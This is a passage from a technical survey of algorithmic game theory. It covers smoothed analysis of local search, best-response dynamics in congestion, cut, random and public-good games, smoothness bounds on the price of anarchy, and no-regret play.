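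Chen and colleagues show that the factor $\log n$ in this argument is unavoidable for blocks of consecutive moves. By leaving some moves out of a block, they reduce the factor to $\sqrt{\log n}$, which lowers the bound to $\phi n^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$ for every graph. For complete graphs, Angel, Bubeck and colleagues (2016) had already proved a polynomial bound of order $\phi^5n^{15.1}$ in *Local max-cut in smoothed polynomial time*. Bibak, Carlson and Chandrasekaran (2018) lowered it to $\phi n^{7.83}$ in *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems*. These polynomial bounds require noise on every pair of players, so to apply them to a social network, we would have to assume that even strangers have a small random effect on each other.

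Schwartzman (2023), in *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs*, proves a polynomial bound without this assumption for graphs that are sparse everywhere, including all planar graphs. The proof sorts players into layers so that each has few neighbours in its own layer or later ones. In a star, for example, the outer players form the first layer and the hub forms the second. An outer player can move twice only if the hub moves in between, and its two gains then add up to twice the absolute value of its edge weight, which is unlikely to be tiny. The hub also can't move twice in a row, so play continues only if outer players keep moving.

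Schwartzman called proving a polynomial bound for all graphs a major open problem in smoothed analysis, and as of 2026 nobody appears to have done it. The known bounds are too weak to predict how long a particular game takes to converge. For example, with 1,000 players, the bound $n^{7.83}$ is about $3\times10^{23}$.

Noise does not help every kind of local search. *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (Michel and Scott, 2023) studies a process in which up to three nodes change sides together whenever this raises the weight of the cut. It constructs graphs where this process can take $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$ steps even with noise, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt n$.

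### Noise in congestion games

Giannakopoulos and co-authors extended smoothed analysis to congestion games in *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022). In their basic model, noise independently perturbs the cost of each resource at each load. They prove that better-response dynamics reach an exact equilibrium in polynomial smoothed time for a restricted class of congestion games. This class contains PLS-complete games, and without noise some of its games need exponentially many moves, whatever order the players move in.

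For congestion games in general, the guarantee that Giannakopoulos proved in 2023 covers only approximate equilibria. A simple calculation shows why these are easier. Suppose there are $n$ players and $m$ resources, all costs lie between 0 and 1, and players make only α-moves, which cut their cost by more than a factor of α. Rosenthal's potential is then at most $nm$. Each move lowers it by at least $(1-1/\alpha)c_{\min}$, where $c_{\min}$ is the smallest cost of any resource at any load. Play therefore lasts at most

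$$\frac{nm}{(1-1/\alpha)\,c_{\min}}$$

moves. Each random cost is below $t$ with probability at most $\phi t$, so $c_{\min}$ is below $t$ with probability at most $nm\phi t$. With 100 players, 50 resources, φ = 1 and α = 1.1, play stops within 27.5 billion moves with probability at least 99%. If each player has just two strategies, there are about $10^{30}$ outcomes. To get a similar bound for exact equilibria, we would need to rule out tiny differences between sums of costs, and there may be exponentially many such differences.

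The noise is independent across resources, which is a strong assumption for real networks. If a planner uses one delay formula for every road, an error in the formula affects all the roads at once. A road authority may also set the same toll on many roads, creating exact ties that would have probability zero under independent noise.

### Random potentials

We can also draw a whole game at random. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) studies players who all move at once in *random potential games*, where the potential of each outcome is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. If players take turns instead, play ends extremely quickly.

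Suppose two players have $n$ strategies each, with $n$ large. The first player examines $n$ outcomes and moves to the one with the lowest potential. The second player then examines about $n$ new outcomes, and finds a better one with probability 1/2. After $k$ moves, the current outcome is the best of about $kn$, so the next player finds a better one among $n$ more with probability $1/(k+1)$. Play therefore lasts at least $k$ moves with probability about $1/k!$, and the expected number of moves is

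$$1+\frac1{2!}+\frac1{3!}+\cdots=e-1\approx1.72 .$$

*Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022) derives the exact distribution of the time to reach an equilibrium for any $n$. The mean of this distribution agrees with the one Durand and Gaujal found in 2016 by a different method.

The same reasoning works for $n$ players who take turns in a fixed order, if we ignore the few outcomes that players examine twice. The current outcome is always the best one examined so far, so the $t$-th check finds a better strategy with probability about $1/t$. Play stops once all the other players have checked since the last move and found nothing better. This takes about $e^{\gamma}n\approx1.78n$ checks on average, where $\gamma\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant, but only about $\ln n$ lead to a move. With 1,000 players and two strategies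 each, play takes about 1,780 checks and seven moves on average.

Play reaches an equilibrium in few moves because equilibria are so common. If each of the $n$ players has two strategies, an outcome is an equilibrium when its potential is lower than at the $n$ outcomes one move away, which happens with probability $1/(n+1)$. With 1,000 players, about one outcome in a thousand is an equilibrium. But in a congestion game, at most $nm$ numbers determine the potential of every outcome, and outcomes one move apart often share most of the terms in Rosenthal's sum. The potential can then fall gradually along a long path, which is very unlikely when the potentials of different outcomes are independent.

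### Independent payoffs

In games without a potential, best-response play can fail to converge. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, study two players with $n$ strategies each who take turns choosing best responses. They draw an arrow from each strategy to the opponent's best response to it. Each strategy has one outgoing arrow, so play follows the arrows until it enters a cycle. If two strategies point to each other, they form a pure equilibrium and play stops there. If the cycle is longer, play goes around it forever.

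When the players' payoffs are independent, any given pair of strategies is an equilibrium with probability $1/n^2$. There are $n^2$ pairs, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1. In large games the number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, and about 37% of games have none. The total number of cycles grows like $\frac12\ln n$ on average. Other relations between the players' payoffs give different results:

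| How the payoffs are related | Expected pure equilibria, 100 strategies each | Typical length of the longest cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Both players always receive the same payoff | 50.3 | 2 (all cycles are equilibria) |
| The players' roles are interchangeable | 1.99 | of order $\sqrt n$ |
| Payoffs are independent | 1 | of order $\sqrt n$ |
| One player's gain is the other's loss | about $2\times10^{-57}$ | of order $\sqrt n$ |

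Even if a game with independent payoffs has a pure equilibrium, alternating best responses usually fail to reach it. Each new best response is a random strategy, so play starts to repeat itself after about $\sqrt{\pi n}$ steps on average. Each of those steps has a $1/n$ chance of completing an equilibrium, so the total chance is about $\sqrt{\pi/n}$, or 18% for 100 strategies and 6% for 1,000. Heinrich and colleagues (2021) likewise find in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* that play in a fixed order rarely reaches an equilibrium in large games.

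Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2020), in *When "Better" is better than "Best"*, prove that with independent payoffs, better-response dynamics, in which players accept any improvement, reach a pure equilibrium with high probability if there is one, while best-response dynamics fail to do so. A best responder has only one possible move from each outcome, whereas a better responder may have several, some of which can lead out of a cycle.

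A little agreement between the players' payoffs is also enough for convergence. In the model of Mimun and colleagues, the two payoffs at each outcome are equal with probability $p$ and independent otherwise. For any fixed $p>0$, best responses reach a pure equilibrium with high probability as the number of strategies per player, $n$, grows. An outcome with equal payoffs is an equilibrium if its payoff exceeds $2n-2$ others, which has probability $1/(2n-1)$, so these outcomes alone contribute about $pn/2$ equilibria on average. With 1,000 strategies and $p=0.1$, that is about 50, compared with 1 for independent payoffs.

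### Public goods on a network

Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, study players who contribute to a good that their neighbours also enjoy, such as heating in a block of flats. Each player chooses an activity level $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and needs to do less when its neighbours do more. The best response is

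$$x_i=\max\Big(0,\;1-\delta\sum_{j\text{ linked to }i}x_j\Big),$$

where δ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly neighbours affect one another. With the payoffs that Misiak and Dziubiński give as an example, the game has the exact potential $\sum_i(x_i-\frac12x_i^2)-\delta\sum_{ij}x_ix_j$, where the second sum runs over linked pairs and players want to raise the potential. At each step, one randomly chosen player switches to its best response. Since actions are continuous, play may approach an equilibrium without ever reaching it exactly. The simulations therefore stop once every player is within a small distance of its best response, and they measure time in rounds of $n$ steps.

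Near an equilibrium, the speed depends on the links between *active* players, those with $x_i>0$. Let $\lambda_{\min}$ be the lowest eigenvalue of the matrix that has a 1 for each linked pair of active players and 0 elsewhere. If every inactive player would stay inactive after a small disturbance, the equilibrium is stable exactly when $\delta<1/|\lambda_{\min}|$. Play that starts close enough to it then converges at least about as fast as

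$$e^{-(1+\delta\lambda_{\min})T}$$

after $T$ rounds, if $n$ is large.

A ring of four players, where $\lambda_{\min}=-2$, shows where the condition comes from. Suppose players 1 and 3 are a small amount $h$ above their equilibrium levels, and players 2 and 4 are $h$ below theirs. If player 1 responds, its distance from equilibrium becomes $2\delta h$. This is less than $h$ when δ is below 1/2, but at δ = 1/2 its neighbors' errors keep player 1 at distance $h$. By the formula, cutting the distance by a factor of 1,000 takes about 14 rounds when δ = 0.25 and about 345 when δ = 0.49.

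The eigenvalues of the whole network do not determine the speed. Misiak and Dziubiński compare the ring of four, plus an unconnected fifth player, with a star that has a hub, four outer players and the same eigenvalues. In simulations with ten runs for each value of δ, play on the ring slowed sharply near δ = 1/2, while play on the star slowed only slightly, and at a different value of δ. The star differs because its hub becomes inactive once δ reaches 1/4. Each outer player then has no active neighbour and settles at 1.

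Play can also move slowly while it is still far from its final equilibrium. Suppose a player is inactive because its neighbours' total activity, multiplied by δ, is slightly above 1. If this product slowly falls below 1 as the neighbours settle, the player becomes active late and disturbs them again. Misiak and Dziubiński call this a *reshuffle*, and they construct a network where the set of active players can change arbitrarily many times.

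They trace slow convergence to particular small subgraphs, where either a reshuffle occurs or play is slow even with everyone active. Which subgraphs slow convergence depends on δ. In their simulations on paths, other regular networks and random graphs, play was fast when the network contained none of the slow subgraphs for the given δ, but some values of δ can have many such subgraphs.

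## How good is the outcome before equilibrium is reached?

In a smooth potential game, best responses can bring the total cost close to the price-of-anarchy bound long before play reaches an equilibrium. This happens quickly if the player with the most to gain always moves next, if each mover is chosen at random, or if players ignore small savings. An unfavourable order of moves can keep the total cost far above the minimum for exponentially many moves. In smooth games without a potential, best responses may never lead to a good outcome.

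### Where the factor 5/2 comes from

For affine congestion games, everything rests on the inequality that Christodoulou and Koutsoupias noticed. For all whole numbers $y,z\ge0$,

$$y(z+1)\le\tfrac53y^2+\tfrac13z^2 .$$

Multiplying the inequality by 3 and moving everything to one side gives $5y^2+z^2-3yz-3y\ge0$. For $y=0$ this is $z^2\ge0$, which always holds. For $y=1$ it is $(z-1)(z-2)\ge0$, which holds for every whole number $z$ but fails for $z=1.5$. For $y\ge2$, the left side is a quadratic in $z$ with negative discriminant $12y-11y^2$, so it is always positive.

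Now take two outcomes $s$ and $s^*$ with loads $x_e$ and $x_e^*$. If the players try their parts of $s^*$ one at a time while everyone else stays at $s$, exactly $x_e^*$ of them try resource $e$, and each faces a load of at most $x_e+1$ there. Therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_iC_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})&\le\sum_e x_e^*\bigl(a_e(x_e+1)+b_e\bigr)\\
&\le\tfrac53\sum_e(a_ex_e^*+b_e)x_e^*+\tfrac13\sum_e(a_ex_e+b_e)x_e\\
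&=\tfrac53C(s^*)+\tfrac13C(s).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the inequality with $y=x_e^*$ and $z=x_e$. So these games are (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, which gives the price-of-anarchy bound of 5/2. Apart from unused resources, the two sides of the inequality are equal only when $y=1$ and $z$ is 1 or 2. These are the loads in the three-player game when $s$ is all long and $s^*$ is all short, which is why that game reaches the bound.

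The same proof covers approximate equilibria. In an α-approximate equilibrium, each player's cost is at most α times what it would be if that player alone switched to its strategy in $s^*$, so the bound becomes $\alpha\lambda/(1-\alpha\mu)$, as Roughgarden points out. For affine costs this is $5\alpha/(3-\alpha)$, or 2.89 for α = 1.1 and 10 for α = 2. For α ≥ 3, these values of λ and μ give no bound. But players can take exponentially many moves to reach even an approximate equilibrium, so we also need bounds for outcomes in which some players can still gain a lot by switching.

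### Costly outcomes use up the potential

Let $s^*$ be an outcome with the lowest total cost, and let

$$G(s)=\sum_i\bigl[C_i(s)-C_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\bigr]$$

be the total that players could save by switching to their parts of $s^*$, each on its own. At an equilibrium $G$ is at most zero. For any outcome, smoothness gives $C(s)\le\lambda C(s^*)+\mu C(s)+G(s)$, and so

$$C(s)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}C(s^*)+\frac{G(s)}{1-\mu}.$$

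An outcome can therefore exceed the price-of-anarchy bound only if some player would gain by switching strategies. In the three-player game, when player 1 plays short and the others play long, the total cost is 16. The players' costs after each switches alone would sum to 12, so $G=4$ and the bound is $15+6=21$.

Roughgarden combines this with a potential. Suppose that there are $k$ players, that $0<\Phi(s)\le C(s)$ for every outcome, and that the player who can save the most always moves, with a best response. Congestion games satisfy the condition on Φ if their costs are positive and never fall as load rises. Call an outcome *bad* if $G(s)\ge\varepsilon(1-\mu)C(s)$. If an outcome is not bad, the last inequality gives

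$$C(s)\le\frac{\lambda}{(1-\mu)(1-\varepsilon)}\,C(s^*).$$

In a bad outcome, at least one player can save $G(s)/k$ or more. The player who moves saves at least that much, and the potential falls by the same amount, which is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\mu)}{k}C(s)\ge\frac{\varepsilon(1-\mu)}{k}\Phi(s).$$

So every bad outcome costs the potential a fixed fraction of its value, and no other move raises it again. Since the potential can't drop below its minimum, the number of bad outcomes is at most about

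$$\frac{k}{\varepsilon(1-\mu)}\ln\frac{\Phi(s^0)}{\Phi_{\min}},$$

where $s^0$ is the starting outcome. With 100 players, affine costs, ε = 0.1 and a starting potential 1,000 times the minimum, each bad outcome lowers the potential by at least 1/1,500, and $1{,}500\times\ln1{,}000$ is about 10,400. All other outcomes cost at most $2.5/0.9\approx2.78$ times the minimum, even if play goes on for exponentially many moves.

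Finding the player with the largest saving takes some coordination, but random choice works nearly as well. If each mover is a uniformly random player, the mover saves at least $G(s)/k$ on average. Roughgarden proves that with probability at least $1-1/k$, the number of bad outcomes is

$$O\!\left(\frac{k(\log k+\log\log\Psi)}{\varepsilon(1-\mu)}\log\Psi\right),\qquad\Psi=\frac{\Phi(s^0)}{\Phi_{\min}} .$$

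The extra factor in brackets accounts for the possibility that the players who could reduce their costs the most wait a long time for their turn. Goemans and colleagues had already shown that random best responses quickly bring the expected total cost within a constant factor of the minimum in routing games with linear costs, even if players control different amounts of traffic.

### Can the cost rise again?

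Neither theorem guarantees that all bad outcomes come early. The total cost can rise even though the potential never does. Suppose eight players share a resource whose cost to each user equals its load, and a ninth uses another resource at a constant cost of 10. The ninth player saves 1 by joining the others, but each of the original eight then pays 1 more. The total cost rises from 74 to 81, while the potential falls from 46 to 45.

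For affine costs the potential still limits such increases. A resource with load $x$ contributes $ax^2+bx$ to the total cost and $\tfrac12ax(x+1)+bx$ to the potential, so $\Phi(s)\le C(s)\le2\Phi(s)$. If play passes through an outcome $s$ and later reaches $s'$, then

$$C(s')\le2\Phi(s')\le2\Phi(s)\le2C(s).$$

Once the total cost falls to 2.78 times the minimum, it can never again exceed twice that level, or 5.56 times the minimum. For polynomial costs of degree $d$ with nonnegative coefficients, the factor of 2 becomes $d+1$.

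### Cut games, where the potential measures welfare

The cut game does not have this problem if we define each player's payoff as the weight of its edges to the other side. The potential is then the weight of the cut, and the total payoff is twice that weight, so welfare never falls.

However, smoothness gives a weak guarantee for cut games. Take two players joined by one edge of weight 1, who are on opposite sides in $s^*$ and have swapped sides in $s$. If either player alone switches to its side in $s^*$, it joins the other and earns nothing, so the smoothness inequality requires $0\ge2\lambda-2\mu$. If both are on the left in $s$, only one has to switch, and it earns 1, so the inequality requires $1\ge2\lambda$. The smoothness guarantee $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ is therefore at most $1/3$, although every pure equilibrium of a cut game achieves at least half of the best welfare.

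Anshelevich, Postl and Wexler (2018), in *Assignment Games with Conflicts*, close this gap with a weaker condition. A game is *(λ, μ)-nice* if for every outcome $s$ some outcome $s'$ satisfies

$$\sum_i\Pi_i(s_i',s_{-i})\ge\lambda W(s^*)-\mu W(s).$$

Here the strategies that players try may depend on the current outcome, whereas under smoothness they are fixed in advance. We can therefore let $s'$ consist of best responses. In a cut game, a best response earns a player at least half the weight of its edges. Summing over players, the left-hand side is at least $w$, the total weight of all edges. Since $W(s^*)\le2w$, the game is (1/2, 0)-nice.

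Niceness is enough for fast progress. If the current cut has weight $c$, the players together earn $2c$ and could gain at least $w-2c$ in total through separate best responses. When the player with the largest gain moves, $c$ rises by at least $(w-2c)/k$, so each move multiplies the gap between $c$ and $w/2$ by at most $1-2/k$. After $\frac k2\ln\frac1\varepsilon$ moves, the cut weighs at least $(1-\varepsilon)w/2$. For 100 players and ε = 0.1, that takes about 115 moves, regardless of the starting cut or the size of the weights. If the movers are chosen at random, the same calculation applies to the expected weight.

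Anshelevich and colleagues apply the idea to jobs that choose machines. Each job's cost is the number of jobs on its machine, including itself, plus the number of those that conflict with it, for instance because both need a lot of memory. The total cost is twice the potential, so it never rises when a job makes a best response. With $m$ machines and $n\ge m$ jobs, maximum-gain best responses bring the total cost within a factor $(2-m/n)(1+\varepsilon)$ of the minimum in $O(n\log(m/\varepsilon))$ moves.

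### How a bad order keeps play inefficient

Giving every player a regular turn does not guarantee similar progress. Christodoulou, Mirrokni and Sidiropoulos show this with a cut game in *Convergence and Approximation in Potential Games*. Players 1 to $k$ form a path with edges of weight 1, and another player $v$ has an edge of negligible weight to each of them. Player 1 is on the left and everyone else is on the right, so the cut contains only one edge of the path.

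Players 1, 2, 3 and so on now move in turn. Player 2 has one path neighbour on each side, so its tiny edge to $v$ makes it move to the left. Player 3 could have gained 2 by moving first, but now it also has a neighbour on each side and follows player 2 for a tiny gain. This continues until only player $k$ and $v$ remain on the right. The cut still contains just one edge of the path, now at the other end. If $v$ then switches to the left and the players move in reverse order, play returns to where it started.

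Player $v$ also belongs to a separate cut game with very small weights and exponentially long improvement paths, so $v$ switches sides exponentially many times. After all those rounds, the cut still weighs only about $1/k$ of the maximum.

One remedy is a random order. In a single round in which each player moves once, in random order, the expected weight of the cut reaches at least 1/8 of the maximum. To see why, give each player a random time $t$ between 0 and 1 at which to move. Just after moving, the player has at least half of its edge weight in the cut. Each neighbour moves later with probability $1-t$, and can then remove at most the edge they share. The player therefore keeps at least a fraction $t-\frac12$ of its edge weight on average, which is useful if $t>\frac12$, and

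$$\int_{1/2}^1\left(t-\tfrac12\right)dt=\tfrac18 .$$

Another remedy is for players to ignore small gains. On the path, player 2 would then stay put and player 3 would take its gain of 2. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that if players move only when doing so raises their payoff by at least 50%, one round in any order produces a cut of at least a tenth of the maximum weight.

### Ignoring small savings in congestion games

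*Fast convergence to nearly optimal solutions in potential games*, by Baruch Awerbuch and colleagues, proves a similar result for congestion games. Players move only if they save more than a fraction τ of their cost, and each player gets at least one chance to move in every $T$ steps. The order is otherwise arbitrary. The theorem applies to potential games that have bounded jumps with some factor γ and are *β-nice*, which means that $\Phi(s)\le C(s)$ and

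$$C(s)\le\beta\,C(s^*)+2D(s),$$

where $D(s)$ is the total that players could save through separate best responses. Affine congestion games are 5/2-nice. This follows from the bound with $G(s)$ above, since $1/(1-\mu)=3/2$ and best responses save at least as much as switches to $s^*$.

The difficulty is that the player $j$ with the most to gain may have to wait, and other players' moves may take away that gain in the meantime. Awerbuch and colleagues add up the costs of those other players at the times they move. If the sum is small compared with $j$'s possible saving, bounded jumps ensure that $j$ can still make at least half of that saving when its turn comes. If the sum is large, the other players have already lowered the potential substantially, because each saved more than a fraction τ of its cost. The second case needs the threshold τ because without it those players might have saved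 almost nothing.

Consider the players who could each save more than a fraction $4\tau$ of their own cost, and suppose their possible savings add up to more than a fraction $\delta$ of the total cost. The potential then falls by at least a fraction $\tau\delta/(4\gamma k)$ within $T$ steps. With 100 players, affine costs, $\tau=2\%$, $\delta=8\%$ and a starting potential 1,000 times the minimum, this can happen in at most about 3.5 million intervals of $T$ steps. When these players' savings are at most a fraction $\delta$ of the total cost, the savings possible for all players sum to $D(s)\le(4\tau+\delta)C(s)$, and the total cost in this example is at most $2.5/0.68\approx3.7$ times the minimum. Smaller values of $\tau$ and $\delta$ bring this factor as close to 2.5 as we like, but the limit on the number of intervals grows in proportion to $1/(\tau\delta)$.

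The total cost can fall long before play reaches an approximate equilibrium, because the players still moving may account for only a tiny part of it. With affine costs, the factor is about 2.62 instead of 2.5 when players differ in size. In cut games and market sharing games, play comes close to half of the best welfare if players choose best responses when they move.

Without the threshold, the result fails even for linear costs. Awerbuch and colleagues construct a game in which every player regularly gets a turn, but the total cost is still at least of order $\sqrt k/\log k$ times the minimum after exponentially many best responses. Most of the cost falls on players who form a binary counter. Each of them has an alternative resource that would have a low cost if no one else were using it, but about $\sqrt k$ other players move from one alternative to the next and occupy each one just when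 its counter player has a turn. The counter players therefore never have a reason to switch.

### How many rounds are enough?

In that construction, some players move far more often than others. *On the Impact of Fair Best Response Dynamics* (Fanelli, Moscardelli and Skopalik, 2011) shows that this imbalance is essential. Here a round is $T$ consecutive best responses in which every player moves at least once and at most $r$ times. In a congestion game with linear costs, about $\log\log k$ rounds bring the total cost down to $O(r)$ times the minimum from any start, without any threshold. The dependence on $r$ is nearly optimal, because for any $\varepsilon>0$ the total cost in some games stays at least on the order of $r^{1-\varepsilon}$ times the minimum for exponentially many moves. If all players have the same strategies available, however, the bound is constant for every $r$.

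Progress is so fast because each round roughly replaces the ratio of total cost to minimum cost by its square root. If every resource's cost equals its load, the players' parts of $s^*$ would cost them about $\sum_ex_ex_e^*$ in total at the current loads. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_ex_ex_e^*\le\sqrt{\sum_ex_e^2\sum_e(x_e^*)^2}=\sqrt{C(s)\,C(s^*)} .$$

If the total cost is 10,000 times the minimum, the players' alternatives in $s^*$ cost only about 100 times the minimum, and best responses cost no more than those alternatives. The players who move also raise one another's costs, which adds a term proportional to $r$.

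More exactly, let $R_j$ be an upper estimate of what the players' parts of $s^*$ would cost them just before their last moves in round $j$, divided by the minimum total cost. Fanelli and colleagues prove that the total cost after the round is at most $2R_j$ times the minimum, and that

$$R_{j+1}\le2\sqrt{2R_j}+4r+1 .$$

With a million players who each move once per round, $R_1$ is at most about a million. The bounds on $R_2$ through $R_5$ are about 2,800, 156, 40 and 23, so after five rounds the total cost is at most 46 times the minimum. Further rounds lower this guarantee only to about 33, which is much weaker than the guarantee of 2.5 for equilibria.

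Christodoulou and colleagues show that the total cost after a single round can still be of order $k$ times the minimum, but never of a higher order. In their example, two groups of 50 players choose among resources, each of which costs each user an amount equal to its number of users. Each player can use a resource of its own, a resource shared by its group, or all 50 of the resources that belong to the other group's individual players. Everyone starts with the third option, for a total cost of 250,000.

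Suppose the first group moves first. Its players' own resources are full of players from the second group, so all 50 choose their shared resource. The second group's own resources are then empty, so its players use those. The total cost is $50\times50+50=2{,}550$, or 25.5 times the minimum of 100. In this game a second round would bring the total cost down to the minimum, since the first group's own resources are now empty too. But no fixed number of rounds is enough for every game. After $t$ rounds in a fixed order, the ratio can still be as large as $(k/t)^{\epsilon}$ with $\epsilon=2^{-O(t)}$, which fits the pattern of repeated square roots.

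### Starting from an empty system

The large ratios depend on a bad start. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that, for affine costs, the total cost is at most 4.24 times the minimum if the players instead enter an empty system one by one, in any order, and each picks a best response to those already there.

For costs equal to loads, we can derive the bound from Rosenthal's potential, which is the sum of what the players pay on arrival. No player pays more on arrival than its part of $s^*$ would cost at the final loads plus one, so

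$$\sum_e\tfrac12x_e(x_e+1)\le\sum_ex_e^*(x_e+1).$$

We double both sides and subtract $\sum_ex_e$. This gives

$$C(s)=\sum_ex_e^2\le\sum_e\bigl[2x_e^*(x_e+1)-x_e\bigr]\le\varphi^2C(s^*)+\varphi^{-2}C(s),$$

where $\varphi\approx1.618$ is the golden ratio. The last step uses another inequality between whole numbers, $2y(z+1)-z\le\varphi^2y^2+\varphi^{-2}z^2$. Solving for $C(s)$ gives the factor $\varphi^2/(1-\varphi^{-2})=\varphi^3\approx4.24$. The structure is the same as in a smoothness proof, with the arrival costs in place of the equilibrium condition.

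If the players differ in size, the factor is $(1+\sqrt3)^2\approx7.46$. *A Unifying Tool for Bounding the Quality of Non-Cooperative Solutions* (2011) studies such arrivals in weighted congestion games and takes the worst case over all arrival orders and ways of breaking ties. *The Impact of Selfish Behavior in Load Balancing Games* (2022) treats the arrivals as an online process in which choices are irrevocable and each player need only choose an option close to its best.

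### Smooth games without a potential

All of these guarantees for best responses rely on a potential. In 2004, Mirrokni and Vetta showed that smoothness alone does not provide them. They studied *valid utility games*, in which welfare has diminishing returns, each player earns at least what it adds to welfare, and the players together earn no more than the total welfare. If extra activity never lowers welfare, these games are (1, 1)-smooth, so every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best welfare. Roughgarden reports that in some of these games, however, best responses visit only outcomes with $1/k$ of the best welfare.

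In an example from Goemans and colleagues, described here for 100 players, each player can either act responsibly and earn 1, or act irresponsibly and name a number. A rule based on the sum of the numbers picks one irresponsible player to earn 1.01, and the other irresponsible players earn nothing. A player can always name a number that makes it the winner, whatever the others have done, so its best response is always to act irresponsibly.

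The best outcome has 99 responsible players and one irresponsible one, with a welfare of 100.01. Even if play starts there, one round of best responses makes everyone irresponsible. From then on the winner keeps changing, but welfare stays at 1.01, about 1% of the best. The game has no pure equilibrium. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is at least 1, because acting responsibly guarantees that much, so expected welfare is at least 100. The price of anarchy therefore doesn't predict the welfare that best responses produce.

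This cannot happen when welfare is itself a potential. Goemans and colleagues prove that in *basic utility games*, the valid utility games with this property, best responses by randomly chosen players quickly raise expected welfare to about half the optimum. As in cut games, smoothness guarantees that the players' available gains sum to at least $W(s^*)-2W(s)$, and a randomly chosen player's best response raises welfare by $1/k$ of that sum in expectation.

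Some games without a potential also avoid the problem. In routing games where players differ in size and costs are polynomials, play may cycle forever, but Goemans and colleagues bound the price of sinking by a number that depends only on the degree of the polynomials. In these games, the harm a best response does to others is at most roughly proportional to the mover's own cost, so a large enough saving for the mover also lowers the total cost. In the example with 100 players, by contrast, a gain of 0.01 for one player can lower welfare by almost 1. *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (2024) notes that sink equilibria arise naturally when players' utilities are not perfectly aligned, and derives guarantees for them.

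Cooperation can also limit the welfare loss. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2013) studies dynamics in which groups of players move together to maximise their combined payoff. Under a version of smoothness for groups, long-run welfare with $k$ players is at least $\frac{1}{H_k}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}$ of the best possible welfare, where $H_k=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k$. For 100 players and λ = μ = 1, this is nearly 10%.

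The players in the example best-respond to the current outcome at each move but still have high regret. If they take turns, each player wins only until the next one moves, so it earns about 0.01 per step on average. It would have earned 1 at every step by acting responsibly throughout, so its average regret per step is close to 1 and does not shrink with time.

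## How good is the average outcome when players have no regret?

In the long run, if no player in a smooth game has regret, the average total cost is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the minimum, the same bound as for equilibria. This holds even if the game has no potential and play never settles. In the last example, best responses left welfare at about 1% of the maximum. Players without regret would bring it very close to the maximum, because each can earn 1 per round by always acting responsibly.

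### The extension theorem

Let $R_i$ be player $i$'s total regret over $T$ rounds, which is $T$ times the average regret defined earlier, and let $s^*$ be an outcome with the lowest total cost. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_tC(s^t)&=\sum_i\sum_tC_i(s^t)\\
&\le\sum_i\Bigl[R_i+\sum_tC_i(s_i^*,s_{-i}^t)\Bigr]\\
&\le\sum_iR_i+\lambda T\,C(s^*)+\mu\sum_tC(s^t).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line compares what each player paid with what it would have paid by playing $s_i^*$ in every round. The third applies the smoothness inequality once per round. Collecting the terms in $C(s^t)$ and dividing by $T$ gives

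$$\frac1T\sum_tC(s^t)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(s^*)+\frac{1}{1-\mu}\cdot\frac{\sum_iR_i}{T}.$$

If every player's average regret tends to zero, so does the last term. Roughgarden calls this an extension theorem because the bound that smoothness gives for pure equilibria extends unchanged to no-regret play. If we average over a probability distribution instead of over rounds, the same steps give the bound for every coarse correlated equilibrium, and therefore for mixed and correlated equilibria.

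For example, the players who cycle through the even and odd outcomes in the game with six resources have a total cost of 6 in every round. This is 1.5 times the minimum of 4, which is within the bound of 5/2.

The proof compares each player with one fixed strategy, so $s_i^*$ must be the same in every round. The "niceness" condition for cut games does not ensure this, because the strategies that players try depend on the current outcome. Cut games still have good averages because, in any round, a player's payoffs from choosing left and from choosing right add up to the total weight of its edges. The better of "always left" and "always right" therefore earns at least half of that weight on average. Players without regret thus achieve at least half of the best welfare, although smoothness alone guarantees no more than a third.

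The theorem depends only on the sum of the regrets, so one player's negative regret can offset another's positive regret. Roughgarden reports that this condition cannot be relaxed further. The best bound smoothness can give for a game is exactly the worst cost ratio among distributions over outcomes in which the players' regrets sum to at most zero.

### The price of total anarchy

Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved the first bounds of this kind in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (2008), before anyone had identified smoothness as the common reason for them. Their *price of total anarchy* is the price of anarchy with no-regret play in place of equilibria. They found that it is 5/2 for congestion games with linear costs and 2 for valid utility games in which extra activity never lowers welfare, the same as the price of anarchy in each case.

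In valid utility games, the guarantee holds even if some participants behave arbitrarily. Suppose $k$ players have no regret, and let $W^*$ be the best welfare these $k$ could achieve on their own. In a round with welfare $W$, the payoffs each would have earned by switching alone to its part of that best outcome add up to at least $W^*-W$. Because these players have no regret, their actual total payoff is on average at least this large, and welfare is never less than that total. Average welfare is therefore at least $W^*$ minus average welfare, which means it is at least $W^*/2$. The guarantee fails in congestion games because the other participants can fill up the roads.

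Some guarantees hold for a single player. Blum and colleagues study souvenir sellers who choose each day where to stand in a city, while every tourist buys from the first stand on their path. With $k$ sellers and $n$ tourists, a seller without regret sells to an average of at least $n/(2k-2)$ tourists a day, whatever the others do. With five sellers and 1,000 tourists, that is 125 tourists a day, while an equal share would be 200. The proof compares the seller with one who picks a random rival's position on a random day and stands there every day.

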